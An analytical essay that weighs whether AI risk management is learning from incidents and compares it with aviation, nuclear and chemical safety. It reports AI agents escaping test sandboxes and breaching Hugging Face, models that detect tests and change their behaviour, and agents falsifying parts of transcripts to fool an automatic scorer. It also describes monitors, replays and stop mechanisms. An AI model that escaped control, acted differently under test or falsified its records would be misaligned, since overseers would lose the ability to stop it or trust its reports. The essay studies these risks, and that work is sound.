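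AI systems are easy to test, which ought to be a great advantage in managing their risks. A developer can run a model through thousands of situations in a day, while an airline can't crash thousands of aircraft to test them. Developers can also replay a past incident with new safeguards, which engineers couldn't do with the Piper Alpha disaster. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the records of the July incident. In the replay, they raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it improved the monitors. The alert in September is better evidence, because nobody knew that escape was coming.

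But a model may behave differently when it is being tested. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarizes an OpenAI article of 3 December on the problem. Stronger models detect signs that a situation is artificial and change their behaviour. This doesn't always make them look safer than they are. In one OpenAI study, the models most inclined to adapt to tests obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The car industry had a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly. Engineers could find and remove Volkswagen's code, but nobody writes a model's habits line by line, so there is no such code to remove.

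Records can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than the researchers. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nothing can alter them, which would give investigators a record more like an aircraft's flight recorder.

Tests can also be the most dangerous part of the work, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded during a safety test. OpenAI says that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure when run with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. If so, the July incident is weak evidence about the risk to ordinary users, but strong evidence about the risk of running powerful models with their safeguards off. Developers have to run them that way to learn what they are capable of.

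Other differences make risks easier to manage in AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a regulator would have far fewer sites to watch than the 12,000 in America's chemical accident programme. Developers can simultaneously correct every copy of a model that they host, whereas aircraft manufacturers must wait for airlines to bring in their planes. Developers can also read much of a model's reasoning, a record that investigators of most human errors lack.

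But companies in an industry with few competitors won't necessarily cooperate. American nuclear utilities were willing to inspect one another through INPO partly because most served separate regions and did not compete for customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and Anthropic gave that competition as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.

### Is the regime learning?

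The main argument that OpenAI is learning is that it has responded quickly. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' escape and the alert that led OpenAI to act. In September, the alert came in 15 minutes. OpenAI announced Control Room less than four months after the breach, roughly the time in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Britain took almost five years to introduce safety cases after Piper Alpha. Each repair addressed the step that had just failed, and OpenAI gave up training time and shelved a product. No deaths have been reported from any of these incidents, whereas aviation has usually learned from fatal accidents.

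The argument that risk management is failing draws on the same events. OpenAI's staff saw three warnings before the breach and let the tests continue or restarted them. The company made most of its repairs after an escape, although its models had been getting better at cyberattacks for years. Learning from escapes works only while they are small enough to survive. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. That is a personal opinion, and the September escape was arguably another warning, but nobody can guarantee that future accidents will be harmless.

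The evidence of learning is much stronger in engineering than in the rest of the regime. OpenAI has improved its sandboxes, monitors and means of stopping a job in ways that outsiders could in principle check. Anthropic and xAI, however, have loosened their limits. The White House accord added a promise of inspection but no penalty for breaking it, and companies still set the terms of evaluators' access. The history of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant suggests that such arrangements may not be enough. Its utility ignored years of criticism from INPO, the industry's peer-review body, until the NRC shut the plant.

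The incidents alleged in California could help to settle the matter. For each one, the state could ask when the agents escaped, who noticed first, how long the agents ran before someone stopped them, and when the victim was told. It would be good evidence of learning if OpenAI found the later escapes sooner than the early ones, and before the victims did. If outsiders were still finding them first in the autumn, the new monitors would have achieved less than the replay suggests.
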